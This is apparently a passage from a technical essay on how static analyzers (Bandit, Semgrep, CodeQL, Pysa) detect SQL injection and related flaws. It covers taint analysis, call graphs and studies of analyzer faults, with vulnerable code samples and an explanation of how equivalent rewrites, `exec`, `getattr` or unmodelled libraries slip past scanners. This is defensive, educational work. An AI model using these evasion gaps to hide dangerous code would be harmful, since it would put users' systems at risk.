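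A study of another language, Rust, gives some figures for rules that ignore context. In *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked the warnings of six analyzers on 25 projects. Of Semgrep's 256 warnings, 148 were false. The six tools together raised 1,091 false alarms, and the researchers attributed 156 of them to patterns that were too simple, many of which looked for a single function. Semgrep, for instance, often warned that an outsider might choose which file a program opens just because the program called a function that reads files. Users can turn such a rule off, but then they lose the check altogether.

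The other 935 false alarms came from errors in deeper analysis or from features of Rust that the tools mishandled. Most of the flaws involved memory and concurrency, so the split may be different for injection, but deeper analysis still gives an analyzer more opportunities to go wrong.

### Rewriting programs to test the analyzers

If the two arguments are right, an edit that the parser discards should never change a verdict, while an edit that moves part of a value into another statement often might. Researchers can test analyzers by rewriting programs without changing their behavior, since a good analyzer should give the same warnings before and after. This method is convenient because it doesn't require knowing the correct warnings in advance.

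In *Statfier*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested five Java analyzers. They took small programs from each analyzer's own tests and documentation, most of which break at least one rule. They rewrote these programs in 12 ways, such as moving a value into a variable, wrapping a statement in `if (true)` or adding zero to a number. They then ran the analyzer on each version and compared the number and type of warnings.

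One of PMD's rules looks for encryption keys written into the source code. It reported a key typed directly into the call, and still reported it after the rewriting tool had moved the key into a variable. It stopped when the tool split the variable's declaration from its assignment:

```java
String str = "Hardcoded Crypto Key";   // reported

String str;                            // not reported
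str = "Hardcoded Crypto Key";
```

A PMD developer explained that the rule checked only the value in the declaration, and the developers then fixed the rule. Similar edits turn program 1 into program 2 and then into program 3, where B608 also no longer gives a warning.

The researchers found 79 bugs this way, 44 in PMD, 12 each in SpotBugs and SonarQube, eight in CheckStyle and three in Infer. By the time of publication, developers had fixed 26 and confirmed about 20 more. The largest group, 23 bugs, involved how rules handled variable declarations. Edits that extracted a variable or moved an assignment exposed more bugs than most others. Some rules did not cover an equivalent form of the same code. SonarQube's rule for infinite loops covered `for` and `while` but not `do-while`, much as B608 covers `+` but not `.join`.

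The experiment doesn't test the same-tree argument directly, because the researchers left out changes to comments, indentation and names. CheckStyle checks coding style, so it should respond to such changes. They also didn't move values into separate methods when testing PMD and SpotBugs, since neither tool follows values from one function to another. Missing the Java equivalent of program 4 therefore doesn't count as a bug in either tool, although a developer would still get no warning. The count of 79 includes only cases where the tools fell short of their own design, so people who rely on them will run into more misses than that.

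The same-tree argument also needs adjusting for SpotBugs, which examines bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program. One of its rules flagged a program compiled with Java 8 but missed the same source code compiled with a newer version. A tool like this is sure to give two programs the same result only if they compile to the same bytecode.

In *StaAgent*, Nnorom, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) left out edits that extract a variable or move an assignment, because they judged that these seldom make a visible difference in bytecode. They applied this reasoning to SonarQube too, although the earlier study had traced six of its 12 SonarQube bugs to variable declarations. In their method, a language model takes a rule's description, writes a program that breaks the rule and a test to confirm the fault, and then produces equivalent programs through edits such as renaming variables or adding unreachable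 code. They found 64 faulty rules in five Java analyzers, including 28 in SpotBugs. Developers had fixed two and confirmed three when the paper appeared, so most of the 64 rested on the researchers' own judgement.

Two studies from 2026 extend the work to Rust and include Semgrep. In *Combining LLM and Dynamic Analysis for Universal Testing of Static Application Security*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite programs to test six Java and Rust analyzers, then ran the rewritten programs to filter out bad rewrites. They found 66 faults, 31 of them through edits that kept the program's meaning. The others came from edits that repaired a flaw or added one, so that a warning should disappear or appear. Like programs 3 and 5, these edits test whether the analyzer responds when similar-looking code becomes safe or dangerous. Semgrep accounted for 14 of the faults: seven missed warnings,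 four false warnings and three crashes.

The Rust study that examined false alarms also gives an idea of how often rewriting code changes an analyzer's result. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to propose 163 kinds of edit from the Rust reference manual. They kept those that compiled and left the output of test programs unchanged, then removed duplicates and changes in notation only, such as a different way of quoting the same string, because they expected these to reveal little. The remaining 17 kinds produced 88,453 programs. In 2,922 of them (3.3%), an analyzer lost a correct warning, added a false one or crashed.

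Of those cases, 2,586 were lost warnings and 282 were new false alarms. The imbalance is probably partly because the starting programs came from the analyzers' own test suites, and only a program that already triggers a warning can lose one. The researchers traced the failures to 46 separate faults. Of the 20 in Semgrep, 17 caused missed warnings. Developers had confirmed 17 of the 46 faults.

The 3.3% isn't the chance that a scanner will miss a flaw in ordinary code. Each of these programs is a small example with a limited change, while a real function may combine several such changes, and Semgrep's faults on Rust are little evidence about its Python rules. None of the four experiments tested Bandit, so the case against B608 rests on its published code and the proof above. The experiments show that better-equipped analyzers fail in similar ways, and that ordinary code can cause these failures.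 Programmers routinely give a long expression a name or split it over several statements to make it easier to read, and someone who wants to hide a dangerous call can exploit the same gaps on purpose.

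## How taint analysis follows a value through a program

To report program 3 but not the similar programs that are harmless, a tool has to work out what `q` may hold when the call runs. Data-flow analysis does this by going through the statements in the order they can run. At each statement, it updates a set of facts, such as which variables may contain a visitor's text. Compilers use the same method to find code they can safely speed up.

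### Gen, kill and the control-flow graph

The tool first builds a control-flow graph, which has a node for each statement and an edge from each statement to every statement that can run straight after it. Program 3 has no branches, so its graph is a chain of five nodes. An `if` has two outgoing edges, and the last statement in a loop has an edge back to the top of the loop.

The standard teaching example is a problem called reaching definitions. A definition is a statement that gives a variable a value, and it reaches a later point if the variable may still hold that value there. Each statement has two sets. Its gen set contains the definition it makes, if any, and its kill set contains all other definitions of the same variable, because the statement overwrites them. Lecture notes from the University of Arizona give two equations:

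IN = the union of the OUT sets of all predecessors

OUT = gen ∪ (IN − kill)

IN is the set of definitions that reach the start of a statement, and OUT is the set of definitions that reach its end. In the notes, the equations apply to blocks of statements, and each set is stored as a row of bits, one per definition, which makes unions fast to compute. In slides from the University of Edinburgh, the equations apply to single statements, as they do in the trace below.

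Taint analysis keeps a set of tainted variables. At each assignment, it removes the variable on the left from the set, then adds it back if the right-hand side contains a source or a tainted variable. But if the right-hand side sanitizes the value, the variable stays out of the set, so `name` is clean after `name = int(name)`.

Here is program 3 with both kinds of fact. The numbers in the middle columns are the lines that define a variable.

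| Line | gen | kill | OUT | Tainted after the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `name = request.args["name"]` | {1} | { } | {1} | `name` |
| 2. `q = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '"` | {2} | {3, 4} | {1, 2} | `name` |
| 3. `q += name` | {3} | {2, 4} | {1, 3} | `name`, `q` |
| 4. `q += "'"` | {4} | {2, 3} | {1, 4} | `name`, `q` |
| 5. `cur.execute(q)` | { } | { } | {1, 4} | `name`, `q` |

Line 4 keeps `q` tainted because `+=` reads the old value before it writes the new one. At line 5 the first argument of `execute` is tainted, so the tool reports the call. To explain the report, it can trace the value back from line 4 to line 3, which used `name` from line 1.

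The same procedure does not flag the two harmless programs that the simpler rules wrongly flagged. If line 1 is `name = "Alice"`, nothing is ever tainted. If the programmer first uses `q` for a message and then assigns `SELECT * FROM users` to it, the second assignment removes `q` from the tainted set before the call.

### Branches and loops

Programmers often add a condition to a query only when the visitor has asked for one:

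```python
name = request.args["name"]                # 1
q = "SELECT * FROM users"                  # 2
if name:                                   # 3
    q += " WHERE name = '" + name + "'"    # 4
cur.execute(q)                             # 5
```

Line 5 has two predecessors, lines 3 and 4. Only `name` is tainted after line 3, but both variables are tainted after line 4. The union contains both variables, so the tool reports the call. The report is correct, since an attacker only has to enter something to make line 4 run. Bandit's rule B608 would miss this program, as it misses program 3.

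Taking the union treats every branch as one that can run, because no tool can decide in general which branches a program will take (Oh, 2015). Suppose the program that reuses `q` assigns the fixed query inside `if ready:`. The tool reports the call because `q` still holds the visitor's text when `ready` is false. If `ready` is always true, the report is a false alarm.

In a loop, one pass over the statements may not be enough. This program is contrived so that the taint has to go round twice:

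```python
q = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE FALSE"        # 1
part = ""                                    # 2
for name in request.args.getlist("name"):    # 3
    q += part                                # 4
    part = " OR name = '" + name + "'"       # 5
cur.execute(q)                               # 6
```

`getlist` returns all the names that the visitor sent. On the first pass, line 4 adds an untainted `part` to `q`, and only then does line 5 taint `part`. But line 5 leads back to line 3, so the tool has to go through the lines again with the new information:

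| Round | Tainted after line 3 | Tainted after line 4 | Tainted after line 5 | Tainted before line 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `name` | `name` | `name`, `part` | `name` |
| 2 | `name`, `part` | all three | all three | `name`, `part` |
| 3 | all three | all three | all three | all three |
| 4 | no change | no change | no change | no change |

The tool stops after the fourth round and reports line 6. An attacker would need to send two names, because the program adds the first to the query only while handling the second.

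The rounds must end because the sets start empty and only grow, and with six lines and three variables, the tool can make at most 18 additions. In practice, it needn't revisit every line. *Static Program Analysis*, a set of lecture slides by Møller, describes a version in which the tool keeps a list of statements to process. When a statement's result changes the facts at a later statement, the tool puts the later one back on the list. Lines 1 and 2 would need only one visit.

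### Following the value into a function

Program 4 builds its query in `by_name`, which is in another file. An analysis that stays within one function can treat the main part of `app.py` as a function, but at `q = by_name(name)` it has to assume whether the result is tainted. By default, Semgrep assumes that a function it can't analyze returns a tainted value if any argument is tainted, so it should report program 4. Users who get too many false alarms from functions that return harmless values can reverse this assumption, but Semgrep then misses program 4.

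The guess is no help when the source itself is inside the other function:

```python
def visitor_name():
    return request.args["name"]

cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + visitor_name() + "'")
```

No tainted value goes into `visitor_name`, so the tool does not treat the result as tainted. Semgrep's *Cross-file analysis examples* include a case like this in Java and another in JavaScript, and the free edition misses both. B608 would report the Python version, which has the same shape as program 1.

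To replace the guess, the tool needs a call graph, which lists the functions that each call may run. In program 4, the import statement shows that `by_name` is the function in `queries.py`. When a method call has several possible targets, depending on the object's type, the graph has an edge to each.

The tool next joins the control-flow graphs of the separate functions into one. Møller's slides split each call into two nodes. At the first, the tool assigns the arguments to the function's parameters and moves into the function. At the second, it assigns the function's result to the variable on the left of the call. Program 4 then becomes a single sequence:

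| Step | Where | Tainted in that function |
|---|---|---|
| `name = request.args["name"]` | `app.py` | `name` |
| parameter `name` = argument `name` | entering `by_name` | `name` |
| `q = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '"` | `by_name` | `name` |
| `q += name` | `by_name` | `name`, `q` |
| `q += "'"` | `by_name` | `name`, `q` |
| result = `q` | leaving `by_name` | `name`, `q`, result |
| `q` = result | `app.py` | `name`, `q` |
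| `cur.execute(q)` | `app.py` | report |

Each function has its own `name` and `q`. An extra edge directly joins the two halves of the call and carries facts about the caller's variables, so `name` in `app.py` is still tainted after the call.

### Matching each return to its call

Joining the graphs creates a new problem when a program calls the same function from two places:

```python
def trim(s):
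    return s.strip()

name = trim(request.args["name"])      # call 1
table = trim(" users ")                # call 2
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM " + table)
```

The query is fixed, so nobody can attack it. But the joined graph has edges from the end of `trim` to both places that call it. A tool that follows every edge can carry the visitor's text into `trim` from call 1 and out at call 2, taint `table`, and raise a false alarm. No run of the program can follow that path, because a function always returns to the place that called it. Lin (2015), in *Interprocedural Analysis*, gives a smaller example. A function that returns its argument unchanged appears to return 5 when called as `id(4)`, because another part of the program calls `id(5)`.

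One fix is to give each call its own copy of the function, such as `trim1` and `trim2`, so the analysis keeps the two values separate. But if each function in a chain calls the next one twice, there would be about a million copies after 20 levels. A function that calls itself would need infinitely many copies.

A tool can get much the same effect by labelling each fact with the call that led to it. In the example, it would record that `s` is tainted when `trim` runs from call 1 and clean when it runs from call 2. Recording one call isn't always enough. If both calls went through a wrapper, `clean(s)`, containing only `return trim(s)`, `trim` would always run from the same place and the labels would be identical. The tool would have to record the last two calls to distinguish the two cases, and the number of possible labels grows quickly with each further call it records.

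The third approach is to summarize each function. The summary of `trim` is that its result is tainted if its argument is. The tool applies this separately at each call, so `name` is tainted and `table` isn't. `by_name` has the same summary. The tool computes it once and can then process any call to `by_name` without going through the function again. If functions call each other in a circle, the tool recomputes their summaries until none changes, as with the loop.

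### Turning the problem into paths through a graph

Reps, Horwitz and Sagiv showed in *Precise Interprocedural Dataflow Analysis via Graph Reachability* (1995) how to compute such summaries efficiently for a large class of problems. They "explode" the joined graph by splitting each statement into several nodes, one for each possible fact and one marked 0 for a fact that always holds. For taint, the node (4, `q`) would mean that `q` is tainted just before line 4. An edge leads from one node to another if the first fact makes the second true after the statement runs.

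In program 3, the source on line 1 creates taint where there was none, so an edge leads from (1, 0) to (2, `name`). The whole path is:

```
(1, 0) → (2, name) → (3, name) → (4, q) → (5, q)
```

The tool reports the call because it finds a path from the start to (5, `q`). In program 5, the only assignment to `q` is a fixed string, so no edge leads to a tainted `q` and there is no path.

The method requires a finite set of facts, which a program's variables provide. The tool must also be able to work out a statement's effect one fact at a time and then combine the answers. Taint meets this condition because `q += name` leaves `q` tainted if either variable was tainted, and the tool can check each one alone. A rule that raised an alarm only when two particular variables were both tainted wouldn't meet it, since neither variable would have any effect alone.

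With 20 variables, there are about a million possible sets of tainted variables, and a general method might have to store what a function does to each set. Reps and colleagues' method stores at most (20 + 1)² = 441 edges per function.

They match returns to calls with brackets. Entering a function from call 1 adds `(1` to the path, and returning to call 1 adds `)1`. The path behind the false alarm on `table` contains `(1` followed by `)2`, which don't match, so the tool rejects it. A bracket may stay open at the end of a path, because the program may still be inside the function when it reaches the sink.

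The algorithm uses summary edges to avoid rechecking whole paths. When it finds a path from a function's start to its end, it adds an edge across the call, from the fact before the call to the fact after it. The next time, it can follow that edge and skip the function's body. It also explores a function only for the facts that can reach it.

In the worst case, the running time grows in proportion to ED³, where E is the number of edges in the joined control-flow graph and D is the number of facts. Doubling the number of variables can therefore make the analysis take eight times as long. Ignoring the calling context reduces the bound to ED², so in theory the extra precision from tracking it multiplies the worst-case running time by D.

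Real programs rarely come near that limit, because most statements affect only one variable. With taint on simple variables, `q += name` can pass taint from `name` to `q`, but it doesn't change the taint of any other variable. For problems of this kind, Reps and colleagues give a smaller upper bound of CD³ + ED², where C is the number of calls.

They tested the algorithm on four C programs of 897 to 2,388 lines, looking for variables that a program might read before giving them a value. The problem resembles taint, since a variable computed from an uninitialized one counts as uninitialized too. They compared the algorithm with a simpler one that followed all paths, including impossible ones:

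| Program | Reports, all paths | Reports, matched calls and returns | Time, compared with all paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-parser | 127 | 11 | 1.6 times |
| struct-beauty | 583 | 543 | 3.4 times |
| ratfor | 998 | 894 | 2.5 times |
| twig | 775 | 767 | 1.3 times |

The number of facts ranged from 70 to 142, so the slowdown was far smaller than the theoretical maximum. The benefit varied a lot between programs. On C-parser, 116 of the 127 reports depended on impossible paths, but on twig only eight did. The researchers didn't say how many of the remaining reports were real bugs, and four small C programs can't show how much calling context matters in a modern web application.

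### Unchanged values and derived values

CodeQL's *About data flow analysis* distinguishes ordinary data flow from taint tracking. Ordinary data flow follows a value only while it stays the same. After `y = x + 1`, it follows `x` but not `y`, because `y` holds a new number. Taint tracking also follows anything computed from the original value, including `y`.

Detecting injection requires taint tracking. In program 3, line 3 creates a new value when it adds the visitor's name to the string, so ordinary data-flow analysis would stop following the name there. Programs 1, 2 and 4 also build new strings.

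For other flaws, following the unchanged value is enough. For example, Bandit's check for `shell=True` misses the argument when a programmer has first stored `True` in a variable. Ordinary data-flow analysis can connect the variable to the call, and there is no need to track values computed from `True`.

Taint tracking tends to mark harmless values as tainted. For example, the length of a name comes from the name but can't carry an SQL injection. Semgrep has options that treat numbers and true-or-false values as safe. They depend on working out an expression's type, which is difficult in Python because programs often don't declare types and `+` joins strings as well as adding numbers. Another option restricts tracking to plain assignments and ignores string joining. With it on, Semgrep would stop tracking the visitor's text in programs 1 to 3, unless the user added a rule for joining strings.

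A visitor's choice can also affect a query without becoming part of it:

```python
table = "staff" if request.args["kind"] == "staff" else "students"
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM " + table)
```

The visitor decides which of two strings `table` gets, but the programmer typed both. Semgrep doesn't treat a value as tainted when only the condition that selects it is tainted, so it shouldn't report this query, although B608 does. After a check such as `if table in allowed:`, the visitor's own text still goes into the query, so an ordinary taint rule reports it unless the user has declared the check as a sanitizer.

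### Semgrep's taint mode

Before Semgrep had a taint mode, people wrote search patterns to imitate one. Abal (2021), in *Taint mode is now in beta*, calls these "fake-taint" rules. They raised few false alarms because they described vulnerable code precisely, but they became long and still missed flaws. One missed JavaScript code that stored the visitor's text in a variable and then chose at random between that variable and a harmless string.

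A taint rule lists the sources, sinks and sanitizers, and leaves the tracking to Semgrep. This one would do for the six programs:

```yaml
mode: taint
pattern-sources:
  - pattern: request.args[$KEY]
pattern-sanitizers:
  - pattern: int(...)
pattern-sinks:
  - patterns:
      - pattern: $CUR.execute($QUERY, ...)
      - focus-metavariable: $QUERY
```

The last line makes only the first argument a sink, so Semgrep passes program 6.

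Semgrep's free Community Edition follows a value only within one function. The paid product, Semgrep Code, follows it across functions within a file by default, and users can turn on cross-file analysis. Only some languages support cross-file analysis, and a rule must contain `interfile: true` to use it.

Semgrep warns on its free edition's download page that the free edition will miss many real flaws. The company has an interest in selling the paid one, but the `visitor_name` example shows that the limit is real. Analyzing more files can also prevent false alarms. In one of Semgrep's examples, a rule looks for calls whose argument isn't a constant. The free edition reports a table name that is defined as a constant in another file, while the paid engine finds the definition and doesn't report it.

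Cross-file analysis runs only on full scans of a project, not on the quicker scans of the changes in a pull request (a proposed change that someone may review before merging it). A team that scans generated code only in pull requests wouldn't benefit from it. Semgrep should still report program 4 because of its assumption about functions it can't analyze, but it would miss a source wrapped in a function in another file.

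Memory is the main practical constraint. Semgrep advises at least 4 GB per processor core for cross-file analysis, and preferably 8 GB or more. If preparing a cross-file scan takes more than 5 GB, or the scan runs for over three hours, Semgrep analyzes one file at a time instead. Two scans of the same large project could therefore differ in whether they follow values across files.

In June, Semgrep (2026) announced a redesigned engine, with full scans up to 75% faster. By the company's own figures, the 95th-percentile scan time fell by only 25%, from 10 minutes to seven and a half.

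### CodeQL's local and global analysis

CodeQL turns a program into a database that users can query. Its data-flow graph is separate from the syntax tree. An expression has a node in both, but an `if` statement appears only in the tree because it has no value. CodeQL's guidance for Go is to use the tree only for superficial queries.

Local analysis in CodeQL covers one function, and global analysis covers the whole program. Either can follow unchanged values or taint. Local taint tracking would connect the source with the sink in programs 1 to 3. It has no edges between functions, so it would miss program 4, which Semgrep happens to classify correctly. Global taint tracking would report all four.

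For a global search, the user defines the sources and sinks, and may add barriers, which stop the flow as sanitizers do. According to CodeQL's *Analyzing data flow in Python*, the library has a class for data that arrives over a network and another for code that executes SQL, so users needn't list every web framework and database.

CodeQL describes global analysis as less precise than local analysis, while Semgrep says that its own cross-function analysis reduces noise. Both can be right, because a long path through many functions has more steps at which the tool may have to approximate, but a tool that can analyze a function's body doesn't have to assume what the function does. Semgrep's local analysis makes a cautious assumption that causes many false alarms.

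The need for a source matters for generated code in particular. A model asked for a function that looks up a user may write only this:

```python
def find_user(cur, name):
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

Nothing here reads from a network, so a query that starts from network data finds no flaw, although the function is dangerous as soon as someone connects it to a web page. B608 reports the flaw. A taint rule can too if the user declares every function parameter a source, but this causes more false alarms in complete programs, where many parameters only ever receive fixed values.

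### Pysa's summaries

Pysa is a taint analyzer for Python that Meta developed and distributes with its type checker, Pyre. It relies on function summaries. According to Pyre's *Implementation Details*, a summary records which arguments reach a sink, whether the function returns data from a source, and which arguments pass their taint on to the result.

Pysa needs a starting point for sources and sinks, and gets it from short model files. Pyre's *Pysa (Static Analysis for Security)* includes this model of the `execute` method in Python's SQLite library:

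```python
def sqlite3.dbapi2.Cursor.execute(self, sql: TaintSink[SQL], parameters): ...
```

One model marks only the query text as a sink. Another marks the data in a web request as user-controlled, and a rule forbids user-controlled data from reaching an SQL sink.

Pysa can work out how taint passes through ordinary functions from their code. For `by_name`, it would find that the argument flows through to the result. Suppose the program also has this function:

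```python
def find_user(name):
    cur.execute(by_name(name))
```

From the summary of `by_name` and the model of `execute`, Pysa can infer that the argument of `find_user` ends up in a query. If a web page passes a visitor's text to `find_user`, Pysa reports the line with that call, because that is where text from a source is passed to a function whose summary records a path to a sink. The line may contain no SQL, so the developer needs the accompanying trace to find the query.

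Whenever a function's summary changes, Pysa reanalyzes the functions that call it, and it stops after a full round in which no summary changes. Like Semgrep, it assumes that a function whose code is unavailable returns tainted data if it receives any.

Pysa's sanitizers can apply to a single kind of sink, and its documentation advises making them as narrow as possible. If the model of a function that escapes text for web pages removed all taint, Pysa would miss an SQL injection through the same text.

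### The six programs compared

The table compares the methods on the six programs. The text search matches lines containing both `execute(` and a plus sign, and the syntax-tree rule is B608. The taint columns use `request.args` as the source and the first argument of `execute` as the sink. The programs are short and the lists of sources and sinks are complete, so the last column shows a best case.

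| | Text search | Syntax-tree rule | Taint within a function | Taint across functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (flawed) | reports | reports | reports | reports |
| Program 2 (flawed) | misses | reports | reports | reports |
| Program 3 (flawed) | misses | misses | reports | reports |
| Program 4 (flawed) | misses | misses | reports only if the tool assumes that unseen functions pass taint on | reports |
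| Program 5 (safe) | no report | no report | no report | no report |
| Program 6 (safe) | no report | no report | no report | no report |
| What it needs | any text, even incomplete code | a file that parses | a file that parses, and lists of sources, sinks and sanitizers | the same lists, a call graph, and every file that the value passes through |
| What it costs | one pass over the text | parsing, and one pass over the tree | repeated passes over each function until nothing changes | up to ED³ steps with the method of Reps and colleagues; at least 4 GB of memory per core for Semgrep |

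## Where data-flow analysis also loses the value

Taint analysis across functions classifies all six programs correctly, but ordinary programs are seldom so easy to analyze. Although no tool can avoid every error, even in theory, most missed flaws come from shortcuts that the tool's developers took on purpose or from library functions that nobody described to the tool.

### What no tool can decide

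```python
mystery()
name = request.args["name"]
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

Suppose `mystery` is a long calculation that never touches the database. A visitor can attack this program only if `mystery` finishes. A tool that could always tell whether a program is open to attack could therefore tell, for any calculation, whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to any question about what a program does, rather than how its code is written, provided the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

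The theorem rules out a tool that always finishes, never misses a flaw and never raises a false alarm, whatever program it receives. Almost all developers want their tool to finish, so they have to choose between misses and false alarms. A tool can still be right about the six programs, and about most programs that people write.

The taint algorithm described earlier tends to raise false alarms. It assumes that every branch can run and every call returns, so it would report the program above even if `mystery` ran forever. An analysis that always made such cautious assumptions would be sound, meaning that its result would cover everything the program could do and miss nothing. Rice's theorem therefore explains why a sound tool must raise some false alarms, but not why real tools also miss flaws.

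### Features that tools leave out on purpose

Livshits and colleagues (2015), in *In Defense of Soundiness*, wrote that they knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that was sound. Tool developers generally know how to handle difficult language features cautiously, but they choose not to because the tool would become too slow or report too much to be useful.

The `exec` function shows the problem:

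```python
name = request.args["name"]
q = "SELECT * FROM users"
exec('q += " WHERE name = \'" + name + "\'"')
cur.execute(q)
```

The string passed to `exec` is fixed, so no untrusted text reaches that call. But running the string adds the visitor's name to `q`. A tool that treats `exec` as having no effect will treat `q` as a fixed query and miss the injection. A more cautious tool could allow for the chance that `exec` might change any variable, but it would then mark everything after the call as tainted. A tool could parse this string because the programmer typed it in full, but it couldn't parse one that the program builds while running.

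Livshits and colleagues coined the word "soundy" for an analysis that handles most of a language cautiously but ignores a few features that specialists know about. In Java, these include reflection, which lets a program look up classes and methods by name while it runs, and native code, which is compiled from another language. In JavaScript, they include `eval`. They admit that ignoring these features usually has significant consequences. Few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval`, and a tool that ignores reflection would probably leave most of a program such as the Eclipse code editor unexamined.

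Livshits and colleagues still defend ignoring some language features, and count security analysis among the uses that can tolerate it. A tool that finds half the injection flaws in a program is useful to a developer who would otherwise find none. A gate is a harder case, because an attacker can write the flaw using the features the tool ignores. Livshits and colleagues ask researchers to state what their tools leave out and to compare the results with what programs do when they run.

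### A library that nobody described

This is program 2 with a different last line:

```python
import pandas as pd

name = request.args["name"]
q = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
table = pd.read_sql(q, conn)
```

pandas is a popular Python library for working with tables of data, and its `read_sql` function sends a query to a database. If the tool's list of sinks contains only `execute`, the analysis follows the visitor's text all the way to `read_sql` and reports nothing. Bandit's rule B608 reports the query, because it needs only the SQL text and the `+`.

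Something similar probably happened in the GitHub thread about the contract name, where Bandit reported a query and CodeQL didn't. A CodeQL maintainer said that, as far as they could tell, CodeQL had no model of pandas DataFrames, the library's data tables, and that this was at least one reason it didn't report the query. (CodeQL's developers may have added a model since.) A team that replaces Bandit with CodeQL for its deeper analysis can therefore lose some correct reports.

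The sink can also be a function that few people would think to list. *IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024) describes a flaw in cron-utils, a Java library that handles schedules for recurring tasks. When someone enters an invalid schedule, the library copies the text into an error message and passes the message to `buildConstraintViolationWithTemplate`, which runs any expressions in it. An attacker can therefore enter a "schedule" that deletes files on the server. CodeQL has hand-written descriptions for more than 360 Java library modules, but they didn't cover this flaw, and CodeQL missed it.

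A tool also can't trace data from a web framework that isn't on its list of sources. It can lose track of data that passes through a library function whose code it doesn't analyze, unless it assumes, as Semgrep and Pysa do, that such functions pass taint on.

### A call target chosen at run time

Web programs sometimes use part of a request to choose which function to run:

```python
# actions.py
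def find(name):
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# app.py
import actions
action = getattr(actions, request.args["action"])
action(request.args["name"])
```

`getattr` looks up a function by name. If the visitor sends `find` as the action, the program calls `actions.find` with the visitor's other input. To report this, a taint tool needs an edge in the call graph from the last line to `find`, but that line doesn't name the function. Assuming that unknown functions return tainted data doesn't help, because the dangerous query is inside `find`.

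The tool could add an edge to every function in `actions.py`, but in a large program that can create many edges for calls that never happen. In lecture slides on soundness, Smaragdakis gives the Java version, `Class.forName(str)`, and rejects returning every possible class because that would be too imprecise.

Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2021) measured how many calls their tool, *PyCG*, can find in Python programs. PyCG records which functions each variable may hold, including functions that a program passes as arguments. For example, if a program calls `apply(msg, func)` once with `encrypt` and once with `decrypt`, PyCG records that `func(msg)` inside `apply` may run either. It leaves out `eval` and the effects of `getattr`. If a library's source code is missing, PyCG records the call into the library but nothing that happens afterwards.

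The first author built correct call graphs by hand for five popular packages, each with fewer than 3,500 lines of Python. On average, about 99.2% of the calls PyCG listed were real (precision), and it found about 69.9% of the real calls (recall). A value often has to pass through several calls. If a tool had an independent 70% chance of finding each call, it would find all three calls in a chain only about a third of the time. This calculation is only an illustration, because CodeQL and Pysa build their own call graphs.

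Later results vary with how they were measured. *NoCFG* (2021) reports 89.7% precision and 89.0% recall on five other Python projects. The evaluation compared the tool's output with calls recorded while the projects' tests ran, so a real call that no test exercised counted as an error when the tool reported it. The analysis is sound in theory, but it missed calls in practice because it doesn't cover reflection.

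*Scalable and Precise Application-Centered Call Graph Construction for Python* (2023) presents a tool called Jarvis and compares it with PyCG. In one of the settings where the tools built the call graph outwards from an application, PyCG's precision fell to 19%. Jarvis reached 35%, partly because it takes the order of statements into account. Jarvis's recall was 82% in one setting and 66% in another. PyCG also skipped Python's `with` statement, which programmers often use to open files and database connections.

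*CPyGraph* (2026), the latest comparison, describes a tool that analyzes Python's compiled bytecode and finds every expected fact in its own benchmark. On the 112 small programs that Salis and colleagues published, it only ties with the earlier PyCG. Both tools produce call graphs with no false calls for 111 of the programs and no missing calls for 103. Those programs have no branches or loops, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how well a tool handles large applications.

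*Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) compares a tool's call graph with the calls recorded during a run, and uses language-model agents to work out why the tool missed some of them.

### Data that leaves the program and comes back

In the next example, the program saves a name in one request and uses it in another:

```python
# when the visitor signs up
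cur.execute("INSERT INTO users (name) VALUES (?)", (request.args["name"],))

# later, when someone opens the visitor's order page
cur.execute("SELECT name FROM users WHERE id = 7")
name = cur.fetchone()[0]
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
```

The first query is parameterized, so the database stores `' OR TRUE; --` harmlessly as a name. The code then concatenates that name into the SQL text of the last query, and the database returns every order. No assignment connects `request.args` to the final `name`, because the value left the program and returned through the database.

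A user can declare everything read from a database a source. This works for the example, but most programs read from their databases constantly, and much of that data came from the programmers or from the program itself. B608 reports the last query regardless of where `name` came from.

Data-flow analysis can also lose a value that passes through a file. Many of the shell-command flaws that Li and colleagues examined in real Java projects depended on side effects such as file writes, or on long chains of existing methods that an attacker can trigger in sequence. CodeQL found one of the 13 shell-command flaws in their set.

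### A check that is present but doesn't work

A program that lets visitors download files has to keep them inside one directory:

```python
path = os.path.join("/srv/files", request.args["file"])
if not path.startswith("/srv/files"):
    abort(400)
send(open(path))
```

If a visitor asks for `../../etc/passwd`, the program builds the path `/srv/files/../../etc/passwd`. That text begins with `/srv/files`, so it passes the check. But each `..` means "go up one directory", so the program opens `/etc/passwd`. This flaw is called path traversal.

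If the user has declared `startswith` a sanitizer, the taint tool misses the flaw. Otherwise, the tool reports it, but will probably keep reporting it after the programmer has fixed the check. CVE-2018-1002202, in a Java library for zip files, was almost the same flaw. The developers fixed it by resolving both paths to their final form before comparing them, still with `startsWith`. To tell the vulnerable version from the fixed one, a tool has to work out what text the check compares, and a list of sanitizer names doesn't include that.

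A correct check can also fail if it is applied to the wrong copy of a value. *Unsafe Code Detection Benchmark*, Konstantinov and Iarlykanova's slides for the Black Hat Europe security conference, gives an example from an online shop. One part of the program reads the customer's tip from the web address and rejects negative amounts. The part that charges the customer reads the tip from the body of the request instead. An attacker puts 20 in the address and −50 in the body, and gets $50 from the shop. Most tools treat both places as user input, so they can't detect that the program checked one and used the other.

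Konstantinov and Iarlykanova wrote 33 such flaws for Flask and report that existing tools, which they don't name in the slides, detected none of them. Many of the flaws concern payments and permissions, and an ordinary taint rule has no sink for those, so the result doesn't measure how well the tools find injection. The speakers recommend adopting a convention that a simple rule can enforce. For example, a project can require all code to read request data through one function, and a Semgrep pattern can then report any code that reads it directly.

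### A fragment without a source

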